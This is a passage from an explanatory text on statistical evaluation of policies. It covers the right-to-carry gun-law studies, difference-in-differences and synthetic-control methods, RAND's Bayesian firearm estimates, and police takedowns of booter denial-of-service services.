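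The same regressions showed property crime rising by 2.7 per cent, or about 247,000 offences a year. Lott and Mustard interpreted this as displacement, with criminals switching to thefts in which they were unlikely to meet an armed victim. This is hard to believe because robbery is the violent crime that theft most obviously replaces, and the 1996 version estimates only about 12,000 fewer robberies. Each robbery prevented would have had to lead to some twenty thefts. A simpler explanation is that crime in the adopting states was changing differently from crime elsewhere for some reason other than the laws. That reason could also have distorted the estimates for violent crime.

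### Crack cocaine

One candidate was crack, a cheap smokable form of cocaine that spread through American cities in the 1980s and brought a great deal of violence. According to *Right-to-Carry Laws*, a review of the dispute by a National Research Council expert panel, crime rose especially in large urban areas, which tended to be in states that did not adopt right-to-carry laws before 1992. The regression's year effects remove only a rise that all counties share. If murders rose sharply in New York and Los Angeles because of crack, new gun laws in rural states would seem to have prevented murders even if they had no effect.

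Lott and Mustard tried to account for the crack epidemic by adding the price of cocaine to their regressions. The estimated benefits of the laws grew, with the reduction in murder reaching about 10 per cent. But they had no prices for 1988 and 1989, when four of the ten laws took effect. Higher prices also went with fewer murders but more robberies, so price was probably a poor measure of the violence that crack caused. They also gave each state its own straight-line trend, and the law still seemed to reduce murder, but a straight line cannot match the effect of an epidemic that arrives suddenly halfway through the period.

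Later data allowed a better test, because crime fell after 1992 and sixteen more states adopted the laws by 1999. The panel ran Lott and Mustard's original regression on corrected data through 1992 and then through 2000, and repeated both runs without the controls. The table gives the estimated percentage changes in crime after a law, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

| Years | Controls | Violent crime | Murder | Rape |
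|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1992 | Yes | −1.8 | −9.0* | −5.4* |
| 1977–2000 | Yes | +4.1* | −8.3* | −0.2 |
| 1977–1992 | No | −0.1 | −1.2 | +1.4 |
| 1977–2000 | No | +12.9* | −2.0 | +17.9* |

With eight more years of data, the small estimated fall in violent crime became a rise, and the estimated fall in rape almost disappeared. We would expect this if crack had raised crime in the comparison states before 1992 and its decline then lowered it. But the same argument undermines the claim that the laws increased crime. If the comparison states were recovering from an epidemic that the adopting states had largely escaped, the adopting states would look worse after 1992 whatever the effect of their gun laws.

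### Gaps in the county records

The crime figures came from the FBI, which relies on local police forces to send in their counts, and many don't. Maltz and Targonski, whose 2002 study the National Research Council panel discusses, found systematic underreporting and concluded that nobody should use the county figures to evaluate policies. They did not estimate how much the gaps had changed Lott's results. Gaps that stay the same from year to year would bias the results little, because the place effects absorb them, but a change in reporting that coincides with a law could be mistaken for the law's effect.

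Lott and a co-author, John Whitley, replied by dropping the counties with the most missing data, and said the remaining figures still supported the laws. The panel read the pair's graphs differently, noting that murder had started to fall about five years before the laws and that aggravated assault rose for about three years after them. Only robbery fell straight after adoption.

Researchers also introduced errors. Ayres and Donohue (2002), in *Shooting Down the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis*, extended the county data to 1997 and found that in most states the laws were associated with more crime. Plassmann and Whitley defended Lott's position in *Confirming "More Guns, Less Crime"*, which extended the data to 2000 and reported that murder fell by a further 1.5 to 2.3 per cent for each year a law was in force. They also accused Ayres and Donohue of misreading their own results. Ayres and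 Donohue then found mistakes in Plassmann and Whitley's data. After they corrected these, none of the estimated falls in violent crime was statistically significant, and Plassmann told the panel that the corrections were appropriate. In their rejoinder, Ayres and Donohue maintained that the best data pointed to a slight increase in crime, but described those data as "admittedly quite imperfect".

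### Dozens of controls

The table above also shows how much the results depend on the controls. Murder falls by 8 or 9 per cent with them but by only 1 or 2 per cent without them, and the smaller fall is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Controls are meant to make the counterfactual more realistic, so a result that needs them isn't necessarily wrong. But it does depend on choosing the right ones, and Lott and Mustard used dozens.

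The most questionable control was the arrest rate, which is the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes. If the police in a small county record too many burglaries one year, its burglary rate goes up and its arrest rate goes down, so arrests will seem to prevent burglary even if they don't. A county with no murders in a given year has no arrest rate for murder, so the analysis leaves it out. This would exclude a county where an armed citizen had prevented what would have been the year's only murder. When the economist Mark Duggan dropped all the controls, the estimates for rape, robbery and violent crime as a whole changed from decreases to increases, though the increase for violent crime was not statistically significant.

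Lott and Mustard had anticipated this criticism. They reported that the law's effect looked even stronger in regressions without controls, one of which implies 35 per cent less murder. But these regressions also left out the place effects, so they compared states that had the laws with states that did not, and many of the states with the laws had less crime to begin with. When the panel left out the controls but kept the place effects, the estimated reduction was only 1 or 2 per cent.

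The results also depended on which places were included. Black and Nagin (1998), in *Do Right-to-Carry Laws Deter Violent Crime?*, found no detectable effect once they removed Florida. They also estimated each state's effect separately, using only counties with at least 100,000 people. Murder fell by 28 per cent in Florida and rose by 72 per cent in West Virginia, and none of the other eight states had a statistically significant change. Lott answered that they had excluded 85 per cent of the country's counties and that their West Virginia result came from a single county. This is a fair objection to the West Virginia figure, but it doesn't explain why a national estimate depended so heavily on Florida.

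### Laws passed because crime was rising

Parallel trends can also fail because of why the law was passed. Governor Ribicoff cracked down on speeding after a record year for road deaths, and legislators may likewise pass a gun law because violence is increasing. Suppose crime stays at 100 in a comparison state but rises from 100 to 110 to 120 in a state that then passes a law, and reaches 125 there the next year. Since the last year before the law, crime has risen by 5 more in that state than in the comparison state. But if crime would have reached 130 without the law, the law prevented 5 crimes. If 120 was a temporary spike and crime would have fallen back to 110, the law added 15.

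Lott and Mustard acknowledged that states might have adopted the laws because crime was rising, and argued that their method would then understate the benefits. That is correct if crime would have kept rising, but not if the rise was a spike that would have subsided anyway. They had a better argument for using county data. Officials in the most populous counties had been the strictest about permits, so the laws changed permit practice most in the counties where the rest of the state had most likely imposed them. For those counties, the law was closer to a natural experiment. But crack also did the most damage in big cities, so this argument does not solve the problem of separating the law's effect from crack's.

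Lott (1998), in *Concealed-Handgun Debate*, reported that violent crime had risen until states adopted gun-carrying laws, and that it then fell most in the counties and states that issued the most new permits. The second finding suggests a link with actual gun-carrying, but people may also apply for more permits after a year of unusually high crime, when crime is likely to fall anyway.

The National Research Council panel checked the timing by estimating a separate effect for each year before and after adoption. Violent crime was already rising in the adopting states, relative to the country as a whole, before they passed the laws. It kept rising for a while afterward, then changed direction several times. The big falls came about nine years after adoption. Since the data ended in 2000, only states that had adopted by 1991 could contribute to these late estimates, so they don't measure the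 effects of the sixteen newer laws.

Lott's most durable result also depended on how many years after each law were included. It came from a second type of regression, in which he fitted one trend before the law and another after it. When the panel extended the data to 2000, this regression still showed slower growth in violent crime after the law. For murder, the estimated growth rate fell by about 2 percentage points a year. But when the panel used only the first five years of each law, the fall in murder disappeared. An effect that appears only later could come from the law, as more people get permits, or from the many other things that can change in a state over nine years.

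### The 2004 panel and one dissent

The panel, whose fifteen members included economists, criminologists and statisticians, finished its review in 2004 and published it as the National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005). It concluded that the evidence could not establish whether right-to-carry laws raised or lowered crime, which is different from finding that the laws had no effect. The panel reached this conclusion because small changes to the regressions produced large changes in the results, the original model gave different answers with newer data, and some estimates were imprecise.

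The estimates may have been less precise than the asterisks in the table suggest, because the significance tests treated counties as separate evidence even though states passed the laws. Duggan's correction for this more than doubled the standard error for violent crime, and another method multiplied it by five. The panel considered such corrections unnecessary for these models, but later researchers disputed this.

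James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, dissented only on murder. He pointed out that the estimated fall in murder had survived almost every reanalysis, and wrote that he found it hard to understand why his colleagues called Lott's claims fragile. *The Non-Smoking Gun* (Smith, 2005), a National Rifle Association article that quotes the dissent at length, says that for people interested in the laws, the best evidence was that they "impose no costs but may confer benefits".

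In a written response, the other members of the National Research Council panel agreed that most estimates for murder were negative, but said that several were positive and many were not statistically significant. They argued that the published results contradicted one another, so some had to be wrong, and that Wilson had given no way to tell which were right. Wilson had also suggested that Lott's findings might depend on the large changes in crime during the 1990s. The others replied that the researchers in every study claimed to have allowed for such trends, so if the law's effect varied over time, all the models were wrong.

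Wilson was right that murder stood out, since the estimated fall stayed at 8 or 9 per cent in the original model when the panel added newer data. But the estimate depended on which controls were used, and in the trend model it depended on whether the later years were included. His statement that the laws did no harm is harder to defend, because seven of the nine crime categories showed statistically significant increases in the original model with data to 2000. A reader who rejects those increases because the model is bad would need a separate reason to accept its estimate for murder.

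The panel doubted that more work of the same kind would settle the matter unless many more states adopted or repealed the laws. It recommended studying whether people carried more guns after a law passed, and asking criminals whether the laws had changed their behaviour.

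## Why the same crime data gave opposite answers, 2004–2024

Later research supported the panel's doubts. *Justify your model*, a presentation by Schell, Morral and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND, collected seven estimates of how right-to-carry laws affected murder, from papers published between 2005 and 2014. The estimates ranged from 5 per cent fewer murders to 7 per cent more, although the papers used similar or identical data. Two of the estimates, rises of 1 per cent and 6 per cent, came from the same paper, which allowed for lasting differences between states in a different way for each. Only the larger of the two was statistically significant.

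The seven papers disagreed because they made different assumptions, some of which had to be wrong, so averaging their results would not help. Averaging helps when separate samples disagree by chance, because their errors tend to cancel out. Over the following years, statisticians worked out which assumptions distort the results most.

### Laws that never existed

*How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, 2004) tested the method on made-up laws. This is a placebo test, which runs the same analysis where no effect can exist to see how often it finds one.

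Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan took American survey data on women's wages from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 of the 50 states and a year between 1985 and 1995 at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law that year. They ran the usual regression, then repeated the exercise at least 200 times with new invented laws. Because the laws were invented, a test at the 5 per cent level should have found an effect in about 5 per cent of the runs. When they used individual women's wages, the test found an effect in 67.5 per cent of the runs, and in about 44 per cent after they allowed for shocks that hit all the women in a state in the same year.

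Most of the remaining false alarms came from autocorrelation, here the carry-over of high or low wages from one year to the next. The law variable also stays the same for years, since it switches from 0 to 1 once and never goes back. When a spell of high wages happens to follow an invented law, the regression treats each year of the spell as separate evidence that the law works. The correlation between neighbouring years was 0.51, and by the rule of thumb given earlier, 21 such years carry about as much information as seven independent ones. The true equivalent was probably fewer than seven, because the correlation faded more slowly than that rule assumes.

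Bertrand and colleagues checked this explanation by inventing laws that switched on and off in random years, and the false-alarm rate fell to 5 per cent. The rate also fell, to about 8 per cent, when the data covered only five years. Using fewer states made little difference.

The false effects averaged about 2 per cent of wages, a plausible result that an economist might publish. Bertrand and colleagues found 92 difference-in-differences papers in six economics journals from 1990 to 2000. Of these, 65 were vulnerable to the problem and only five tried to correct it. Four of the five used a method that still produced false effects 24 per cent of the time in the wage data.

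One better correction is to average all the years before the law into one figure per state and all the years after it into another, so that individual years are no longer counted as separate pieces of evidence. Another is to cluster by state, which treats each state's whole history as a single piece of evidence. This works well with about 50 states but less well with few. Bertrand and colleagues also suggested comparing a real law's estimated effect with those of the invented laws. If the real law's effect is larger than 95 per cent of them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

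The placebo laws suggest that Mark Duggan was right to make such a correction in the gun dispute, although the National Research Council panel had considered it unnecessary.

### Fictitious gun laws and real deaths

RAND's *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018) repeated the test with gun deaths instead of wages. The researchers took the actual death rates of the 50 states from 1979 to 2014 and gave fictitious laws to 3, 15 or 35 randomly chosen states, each with its own random starting date. In some runs the laws had no effect, and in others the researchers altered the death figures so that a law would add or prevent 1,000 deaths a year if the whole country had it, a change of about 3 per cent. These laws either took full effect immediately or did so over five years. The researchers created 5,000 data sets for each combination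 and tried more than 100 methods on them.

The table shows how often some of those methods found a statistically significant effect when there was none. A correct method would do so 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | No correction | Clustered by state |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, weighted by population | 62% | 20% |
| The same, on logarithms | 65% | 21% |
| The same as the first row, plus a trend for each state | 51% | 19% |
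| Difference-in-differences, unweighted | 45% | 12% |
| RAND's recommended model | 3% | 12% |

Lott and Mustard's regression is the type shown in the second row. Clustering helped these regressions, but much less when few states had the law. When only three states had it, the weighted version in the first row still gave false alarms 29 per cent of the time. Schell and colleagues estimated that a typical test in the gun literature had a false-alarm rate closer to one in six than to the claimed one in 20. At that rate, a paper reporting 30 tests would contain about five significant results even if the law had no effect.

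The recommended model predicts each year's deaths from the year before:

ln(death rate) = year effect + γ·ln(last year's death rate) + δ·(law this year − law last year) + controls

The model treats deaths as counts and allows for larger chance swings in the rates of small states. In these data γ is about 0.9, so a state with an unusually high rate should move about a tenth of the way back towards the national average the next year. The model therefore predicts some improvement after a record year, which Governor Ribicoff's comparison did not allow for.

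The term in brackets is 1 in the year a law starts and 0 in every other year. Earlier models that included last year's rate used the ordinary law variable, which stays at 1 in later years, and this badly distorts the estimate. Suppose a law permanently raises deaths by 10 per cent. In its second year, last year's rate is already 10 per cent higher, so that rate accounts for about 9 of the 10 points in the model, and the law appears to have added only 1. Schell and colleagues found that models with the ordinary variable recovered just 13 per cent of the true effect in the worst case.

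Even the recommended model usually missed real effects. On average, it detected the change of 1,000 deaths 21 per cent of the time. This rose to 50 per cent when 35 states had the law and the effect was immediate, but was only 8 per cent with three states. The weighted difference-in-differences regression detected it 9 per cent of the time on average, after the researchers adjusted the regression to give the correct number of false alarms.

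When a method has low statistical power, meaning that it usually misses a real effect, its significant results are also misleading. If a method detects an effect 21 per cent of the time, an estimate must be about 1.7 times the true effect to count as significant. A real change of 3 per cent can then be published as a significant result only if it is estimated at 5 per cent or more. When three states had a law with a gradual effect, 18 per cent of the recommended model's significant estimates pointed in the wrong direction, as did up to 37 per cent of those from other models. Two honest research teams could therefore easily publish opposite findings about the same law.

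More data cannot solve the problem of low statistical power, because the researchers already had every recorded firearm death in the country for 36 years. They also knew exactly how long each fictitious law took to work. Nobody knows this about a real law, so studies of real laws probably have even less power.

The simulation assigned laws at random, but real laws aren't passed at random. Its false-alarm rates therefore measure how often a method mistakes chance variation for the effect of a law, and a method that passes the test could still mistake the effect of crack cocaine for that of a law. The recommended model also depends heavily on researchers' assumptions about timing. If they expect an immediate effect and the law takes a year longer to work, the model may miss the effect entirely.

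Schell and colleagues left out the type of regression behind Lott's most durable result, in which a law permanently changes the trend in crime. In this model, the law's effect grows forever. If a law lowers the annual growth rate of murder by 2 percentage points, as that regression suggested, the murder rate after 20 years will be a third lower than it would have been without the law. Schell and colleagues wrote that nobody had offered a theory to justify an effect that keeps growing.

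The best model also depends on the outcome being studied. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, ran a similar simulation on opioid deaths from 1999 to 2016. A model that used the previous year's rate again did best overall, but this time it was a simple linear one. The type of model that had done best for firearm deaths gave considerably biased estimates. A researcher studying reports of fraud or deepfakes would need to test methods on those reports with placebo laws before choosing one.

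### Late adopters compared with early ones

Bertrand and colleagues set bias aside and looked only at how uncertain the estimates were. But under staggered adoption, where the same law reaches different places at different dates, the standard regression can also be wrong on average, even if parallel trends hold perfectly.

In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon published a decomposition of that regression, which *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. The regression's estimate is a weighted average of many comparisons between two groups of places. Some compare places that have just adopted a law with places that don't have it yet. Others compare late adopters with places that already have the law.

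In an invented example, the early and late states would each have 100 crimes a year without any law. The early state's law adds 10 crimes in year 2 and 30 in year 3, and the late state's law adds 10 in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late state | 100 | 100 | 110 |

From year 1 to year 2, the late state is a good comparison for the early one, and the estimate is (110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = +10, which is correct. From year 2 to year 3, the regression uses the early state as the comparison for the late one:

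(110 − 100) − (130 − 110) = 10 − 20 = −10

The late state's law seems to have prevented 10 crimes, although every true effect is an increase in crime. Crime in the early state rose by 20 because the harmful effect of its own law was growing, and the calculation uses that rise as the estimate of what would have happened in the late state without its law. The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight here, so its estimate is exactly zero, while the average of the three true effects is 16.7.

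*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) describes the problem in terms of negative weights. In the example, the regression multiplies the early state's effects by 1 and −½, and the late state's effect by ½, which gives 10 − 15 + 5 = 0. Because the early state's year 3 effect has a negative weight, more harm from its law in that year makes the laws appear more beneficial overall.

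If the early state's effect had stayed at 10, both comparisons would have given the right answer. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that the regression gives a sensible average when effects differ between places but don't change over time, though it adds that constant effects are often implausible. A right-to-carry law's effect, for example, could well grow as more people get permits.

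The longer data sets in the gun dispute were exposed to this bias, because the regressions partly compared states that adopted the laws after 1992 with states that already had them. If the laws' effect on crime grew each year, the bias would have hidden some of that effect, whether the laws increased crime or reduced it. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study of American minimum wages, where comparisons with states that had already raised their wage pulled the overall estimate below what the sound comparisons gave.

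Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, two econometricians, proposed a remedy that many researchers now use. They estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year, comparing them only with places that have not adopted yet or never do, and then average the results with weights that the researcher chooses openly. If the example had a third state that never passed the law and stayed at 100 crimes, this method would recover all three effects, 10, 30 and 10. Without a third state, nobody could estimate any effect for year 3, because both states have the law by then. The method still needs parallel trends, and it gets less precise as the unexposed places run out, as they do with a popular law or a product that soon reaches everyone.

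### A synthetic Texas

Even among places without the law, some make better comparisons than others. Synthetic control replaces the researcher's own choice with a weighted mix of unexposed places that matches the exposed place's past. In its simplest form, the computer searches for the weights w that give the smallest possible value of

sum over the years before the law of (exposed state's rate − w₁·rate₁ − w₂·rate₂ − …)²

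where rate₁, rate₂ and so on are the crime rates of the comparison states. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. After the law, the mix carries on as the counterfactual, and the gap between it and the real state is the estimated effect.

*Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017) applied the method to 33 states that adopted right-to-carry laws between 1981 and 2007. It compared each state only with states that had no such law until at least ten years later, or never had one, which avoids the staggered-adoption problem. For Texas, whose law took effect in 1996, the best match was 57.7 per cent California, 32.6 per cent Wisconsin and 9.7 per cent Nebraska.

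Violent crime fell by 19.7 per cent in Texas between 1996 and 2006, but by 31.0 per cent in synthetic Texas. By 2006 the real rate was 517 per 100,000 people, 20.4 per cent higher than the synthetic rate of 430. Donohue and colleagues subtracted the 1996 gap of 3.6 per cent and estimated that the law had raised violent crime by 16.9 per cent.

Readers can see and judge exactly what Texas is being compared with, which is harder in a regression with thousands of counties. More than half of synthetic Texas is California, so anything that reduced violent crime in California after 1996 but not in Texas, such as a faster decline in the crack epidemic, would count as harm done by the Texas law.

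The method also fails for unusual places. Maine had about 186 violent crimes per 100,000 people before its law. The rate for its synthetic version is a weighted average of other states' rates, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them. When Maine adopted the law, its rate was already 37.9 per cent below that of its synthetic version. The estimate that the law then reduced violent crime by 16.5 per cent is therefore very unreliable.

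Across the 31 states with ten years of later data, the average estimate was a 14.3 per cent increase in violent crime. Leaving out Maine and four other badly matched states lowered it only to 13.7 per cent. The estimates for murder and property crime were also positive, but not statistically significant. The journal version, Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019), gives the same range of 13 to 15 per cent for violent crime after ten years.

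### Ranking the placebos

A standard error is the usual measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance. A synthetic control for one state has no ordinary standard error, so researchers use placebos here too. They pretend that each comparison state passed the law, build a synthetic version of it, and record the gap. Then they rank the real state's gap among all the others. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, is

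p = (number of units with a gap at least as large, counting the real one) ÷ (total number of units)

The count always includes the real state, so p can never be smaller than 1 divided by the number of units. Texas had 14 possible comparison states, so even if its gap were the largest, p would be 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. Passing the usual 5 per cent test takes at least 19 comparison units. The study of Connecticut's 1995 handgun-permit law had 39, so p could be as low as 2.5 per cent. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, reports that the researchers estimated the law had cut gun murders by 40 per cent, and found a smaller reduction when they used difference-in-differences.

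Donohue and colleagues got round this limit by pooling states. They drew 500 sets of random adoption dates, estimated the average effect for each set, and counted how many of these effects were at least as large as the one estimated from the real dates. For the tenth year, 3.2 per cent were. The result had looked far more certain under the conventional test, where the estimate was nearly five times its standard error. For the fifth year, the estimated increase of 6.9 per cent was significant at the 1 per cent level by the conventional test, but 9.4 per cent of the random sets produced an effect at least that large, so it was not significant even at the 5 per cent level by the second test.

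A placebo ranking is fair only if any of the ranked states could just as well have been the one that changed its law. In *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies*, Schell, Smart and Morral (2022) argue that this rarely holds for gun laws unless the comparison states closely resemble the exposed one. A small state's crime rate fluctuates more than a large one's, so a small state will often show a big gap by chance. Schell and colleagues recommend treating studies of a single state as exploratory.

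Changing the method did not end the dispute over controls either. When Donohue and colleagues ran Lott and Mustard's regression on data through 2014, they found a statistically insignificant 1.4 per cent fall in violent crime. The regression included 36 variables for the shares of different age, sex and racial groups. When they cut these to six, the estimate became a significant 10 per cent rise. They had good reason to distrust the 36 variables, which overlapped so much that the regression linked one group of men in their thirties to enormous increases in crime and the matching group of women to enormous decreases. Still, the choice of controls again determined whether the estimate was a rise or a fall. The regression was also of a weighted type that gave false alarms 20 per cent of the time in RAND's simulation of firearm deaths.

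The synthetic controls gave similar results with either set of control variables. However, Donohue and colleagues matched states on their crime rate in every earlier year, which probably left the other variables with little influence on the weights, so the similarity is only limited reassurance. The 11 states that adopted the laws between 2000 and 2014 provide better support. The crack epidemic had subsided by then, and the regressions for those states also pointed to more crime.

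### Flat lines before a law

Donohue and colleagues also defended their regression with a pre-trend test. They estimated the gap in violent crime between adopting and other states separately for each of the ten years before and after a law. With their own controls, the gap stayed close to zero for eight years before adoption and then began to rise. With Lott and Mustard's controls, it fell by about 5 percentage points over the decade before the laws and rose by about 6 over the decade after. A regression that compares the average gap before adoption with the average after shows almost no effect in this second case, because the fall and the rise nearly cancel out.

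The falling line is good evidence against Lott and Mustard's model. The flat line is weaker evidence for the other model because, as Griffin and colleagues point out, no test on earlier years can confirm parallel trends.

A test on earlier years may also miss a real trend. Suppose crime in the adopting states drifts upwards by 2 crimes a year relative to the other states, and the standard error of the estimated drift is also 2. A test at the 5 per cent level will detect the drift only 17 per cent of the time; otherwise, the researcher will report that the trends were parallel. Five years after the law, the drift will have added 10 crimes that the researcher attributes to the law.

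In *Pretest with Caution* (2022), the economist Jonathan Roth found that in published economics papers, the usual tests for existing trends often had little chance of detecting trends large enough to produce much of the reported effect. He also showed that publishing only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. If the gap is really rising, it tends to look flat when chance has pushed it down in the last year before the law. The effect is usually measured from that year, so the low starting point exaggerates the rise that follows.

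### Bounds in place of a single number

Rambachan and Roth proposed in 2023 that researchers state how far from parallel the trends might have been, rather than ask whether they were parallel. One of their rules assumes that, without the law, the gap between the two groups would have changed in any year by at most M times its largest yearly change before the law.

Suppose the largest earlier change was 3 crimes, and difference-in-differences gives an effect of +10 in the first year. Leaving sampling error aside, the true effect then lies between 10 − 3M and 10 + 3M:

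| M | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | −2 | 22 |

The conclusion that crime rose holds until M reaches about 3.3. To reject it, a critic must argue that something more than three times as disruptive as anything in the earlier data happened just after the law, which is a much more specific claim than "the trends may not have been parallel". The bounds widen with time because the drift can accumulate each year. With M at 1, they are plus or minus 3 crimes after one year and 30 after ten. This is a problem for the gun literature, where the largest estimated effects come about a decade after adoption.

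Charles Manski and John Pepper had applied a similar idea to right-to-carry laws in 2018. They compared Virginia, which adopted its law in 1989, with neighbouring Maryland, which had none. They limited how much the difference between the two states could change over time and how much crime in each state could change from year to year. Under the limits they preferred, the law seemed to increase some crimes and reduce others, and for some crimes the direction changed with the year. With looser limits, the bounds on the law's effect soon included both increases and decreases. This explains much of the old dispute, because each side had in effect set different limits to zero and so got a precise answer. The method's weakness is that somebody still has to choose the limits, and the data can suggest reasonable ones but cannot prove them right.

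### Probabilities from RAND, 2020 and 2024

Since significance tests had so little power, RAND's researchers stopped relying on them and used Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which states how likely different effects are before anyone looks at the data, and then updates it using the data. RAND took its prior from a survey of gun-policy experts. It treated increases and decreases in deaths as equally likely, and gave a 95 per cent probability that any one law would change the death rate by no more than about 20 per cent.

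A simplified calculation shows the difference. On a logarithmic scale, the prior is centred on 0 with a spread of 0.10. If the data suggest an increase of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10, an analyst using a significance test would report no detectable effect. The Bayesian estimate would be 0.05, halfway between the prior and the data, with a 76 per cent probability that the law increased deaths. If the standard error were 0.30, that probability would be 54 per cent, hardly more than the prior's 50 per cent.

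In 2020 the team published results for three types of law using data from 1970 to 2016. They estimated a probability of 0.87 that right-to-carry laws were associated with more firearm deaths. For laws that make owners keep guns away from children, they put the probability of fewer deaths at 0.97.

Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) extended the work to ten policies and data through 2019 in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*. Their model was based on the winner of the 2018 simulation and included death rates from the previous two years. They measured each law's effect after five years. The table gives their estimates for all firearm deaths, including suicides, and for gun murders. The 80 per cent interval has an 80 per cent probability of containing the true effect, if the model and the prior are right.

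| Policy and outcome | Estimated change | 80% interval | Probability of an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser concealed-carry rules, all firearm deaths | +5% | −1% to +11% | 0.84 |
| Looser concealed-carry rules, gun murders | +8% | −2% to +19% | 0.85 |
| Child-access rules, all firearm deaths | −6% | −9% to −2% | 0.02 |

The 5 per cent estimate for "looser concealed-carry rules" covers both right-to-carry laws and later laws that let people carry a gun without any permit, so it is not an estimate for right-to-carry laws alone. It also doesn't contradict the 14 per cent that Donohue and colleagues found, because violent crime and gun deaths are different outcomes. Most violent crimes are not killings, and most American gun deaths are suicides.

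A probability of 0.84 is more useful to a legislator than "not statistically significant", which people often take to mean that a law has no effect. But Schell and colleagues state that their probabilities do not include uncertainty about the data or the model, and that a missing confounder could push the estimates either way. If crime would have risen in the adopting states for some other reason, the 0.84 is wrong, and the intervals in the table do not reflect that error.

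The researchers were most certain about the combined effect of the policies. States with all the restrictions had an estimated 20 per cent fewer firearm deaths than they would have had with none, with an 80 per cent interval from 10 to 28 per cent and a probability of 0.99 that deaths were lower. States tend to adopt these laws together, which makes the effect of each law harder to estimate than the effect of the whole package. For example, almost every state that dropped its permit requirement already had a "stand-your-ground" law, which widens the right to use lethal force in self-defence, so the researchers could not test whether dropping permits has a different effect in states without one.

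## Takedowns of online criminal services, 2018–2025

Most of the crimes a state gun law might affect happen in that state. A criminal website can have customers and victims in many countries, so it is hard to find a place that its seizure by police did not affect. Displacement can also take minutes, because customers only have to search for another site. Online crime is easier to study in one respect, because machines sometimes record it whether or not a victim calls the police.

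### Attacks for $20 a month

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to disconnect opponents from an online game.

Booters commonly use a technique called reflection. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the victim's address as the sender's, so the server sends its much larger reply to the victim. Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre run decoys that pose as such servers. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy does not flood the victim. It logs the time and the victim's address, but cannot log the attacker's location.

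*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of these logs to study police action against booters. The researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that many booters display on their sites. Booter owners could invent these totals, so the team checked them for signs of forgery and excluded one site whose figures were regularly multiples of 1,000. The two series were only moderately correlated (0.47), but their large drops came at the same times.

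### Twelve events and five drops

The team fitted an interrupted time series to the weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

ln(expected attacks) = constant + 0.010·week + month effect + Easter effect + δ·drop

The model includes an Easter effect because attacks rise in school holidays. The 0.010 means attacks grew by about 1 per cent a week, or 68 per cent a year. "Drop" is 1 during a period of unusually few attacks and 0 otherwise, and each such period has its own δ. On 19 December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains. For the weeks that followed, δ is −0.393, and e^(−0.393) is 0.675, so attacks were about 32 per cent below what the trend and the season predicted.

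| Event | Attacks compared with the model | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

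Collier and colleagues first looked for drops and then for events that could explain them. With enough events to choose from, this method can find an apparent cause for any drop. Their timeline has twelve dated events in the period, so a drop on a random date would have had about a one in six chance of starting within two weeks after one of them. Chance could easily explain one of the five matches but is very unlikely to explain all five. The other seven events, which included arrests and several sentencings, had no clear effect of their own.

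The Mirai result is hard to believe because it implies that sentencing one of the network's creators to six months' home confinement had a larger effect than closing 15 sites. The researchers themselves concluded that court cases had no consistent effect and that other events may have disrupted the market that autumn.

This also matters for the FBI's operation because, by the published dates, the Mirai drop lasted eight weeks, from 24 October to 19 December, the day of the seizures. Attacks were therefore further below the trend before the seizures than after them. The seizures may still have prevented attacks, since the market might otherwise have recovered, as it had after earlier drops. The booters' own totals support this, as growth resumed only in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. But the 32 per cent fall is measured against a trend that attacks had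 already dropped below two months before the seizures.

Differences between countries give some further support. After the December seizures, attacks on American targets were 49 per cent below the level the model predicted, while those on French targets hardly changed, perhaps because France has a large French-language booter market. After the Webstresser seizure, however, attacks on Dutch targets rose by 146 per cent for four weeks, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. A researcher who had used the Netherlands as the comparison for another country would have greatly overestimated the seizure's success in that country.

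### The same seizures without a fall in attacks

In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where networks pass data to one another. To learn what booter traffic looks like, they bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own equipment, which made this one of the few experiments with a criminal service in which the victim can consent.

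The researchers then compared the 30 days before the seizures with the 30 days after, and repeated the comparison with 40-day periods. At the exchange, requests to one type of reflecting server fell to less than 30 per cent of their earlier level. But traffic from reflecting servers to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack. Whether the operation appears to have worked therefore depends on whether requests or attacks on victims are measured.

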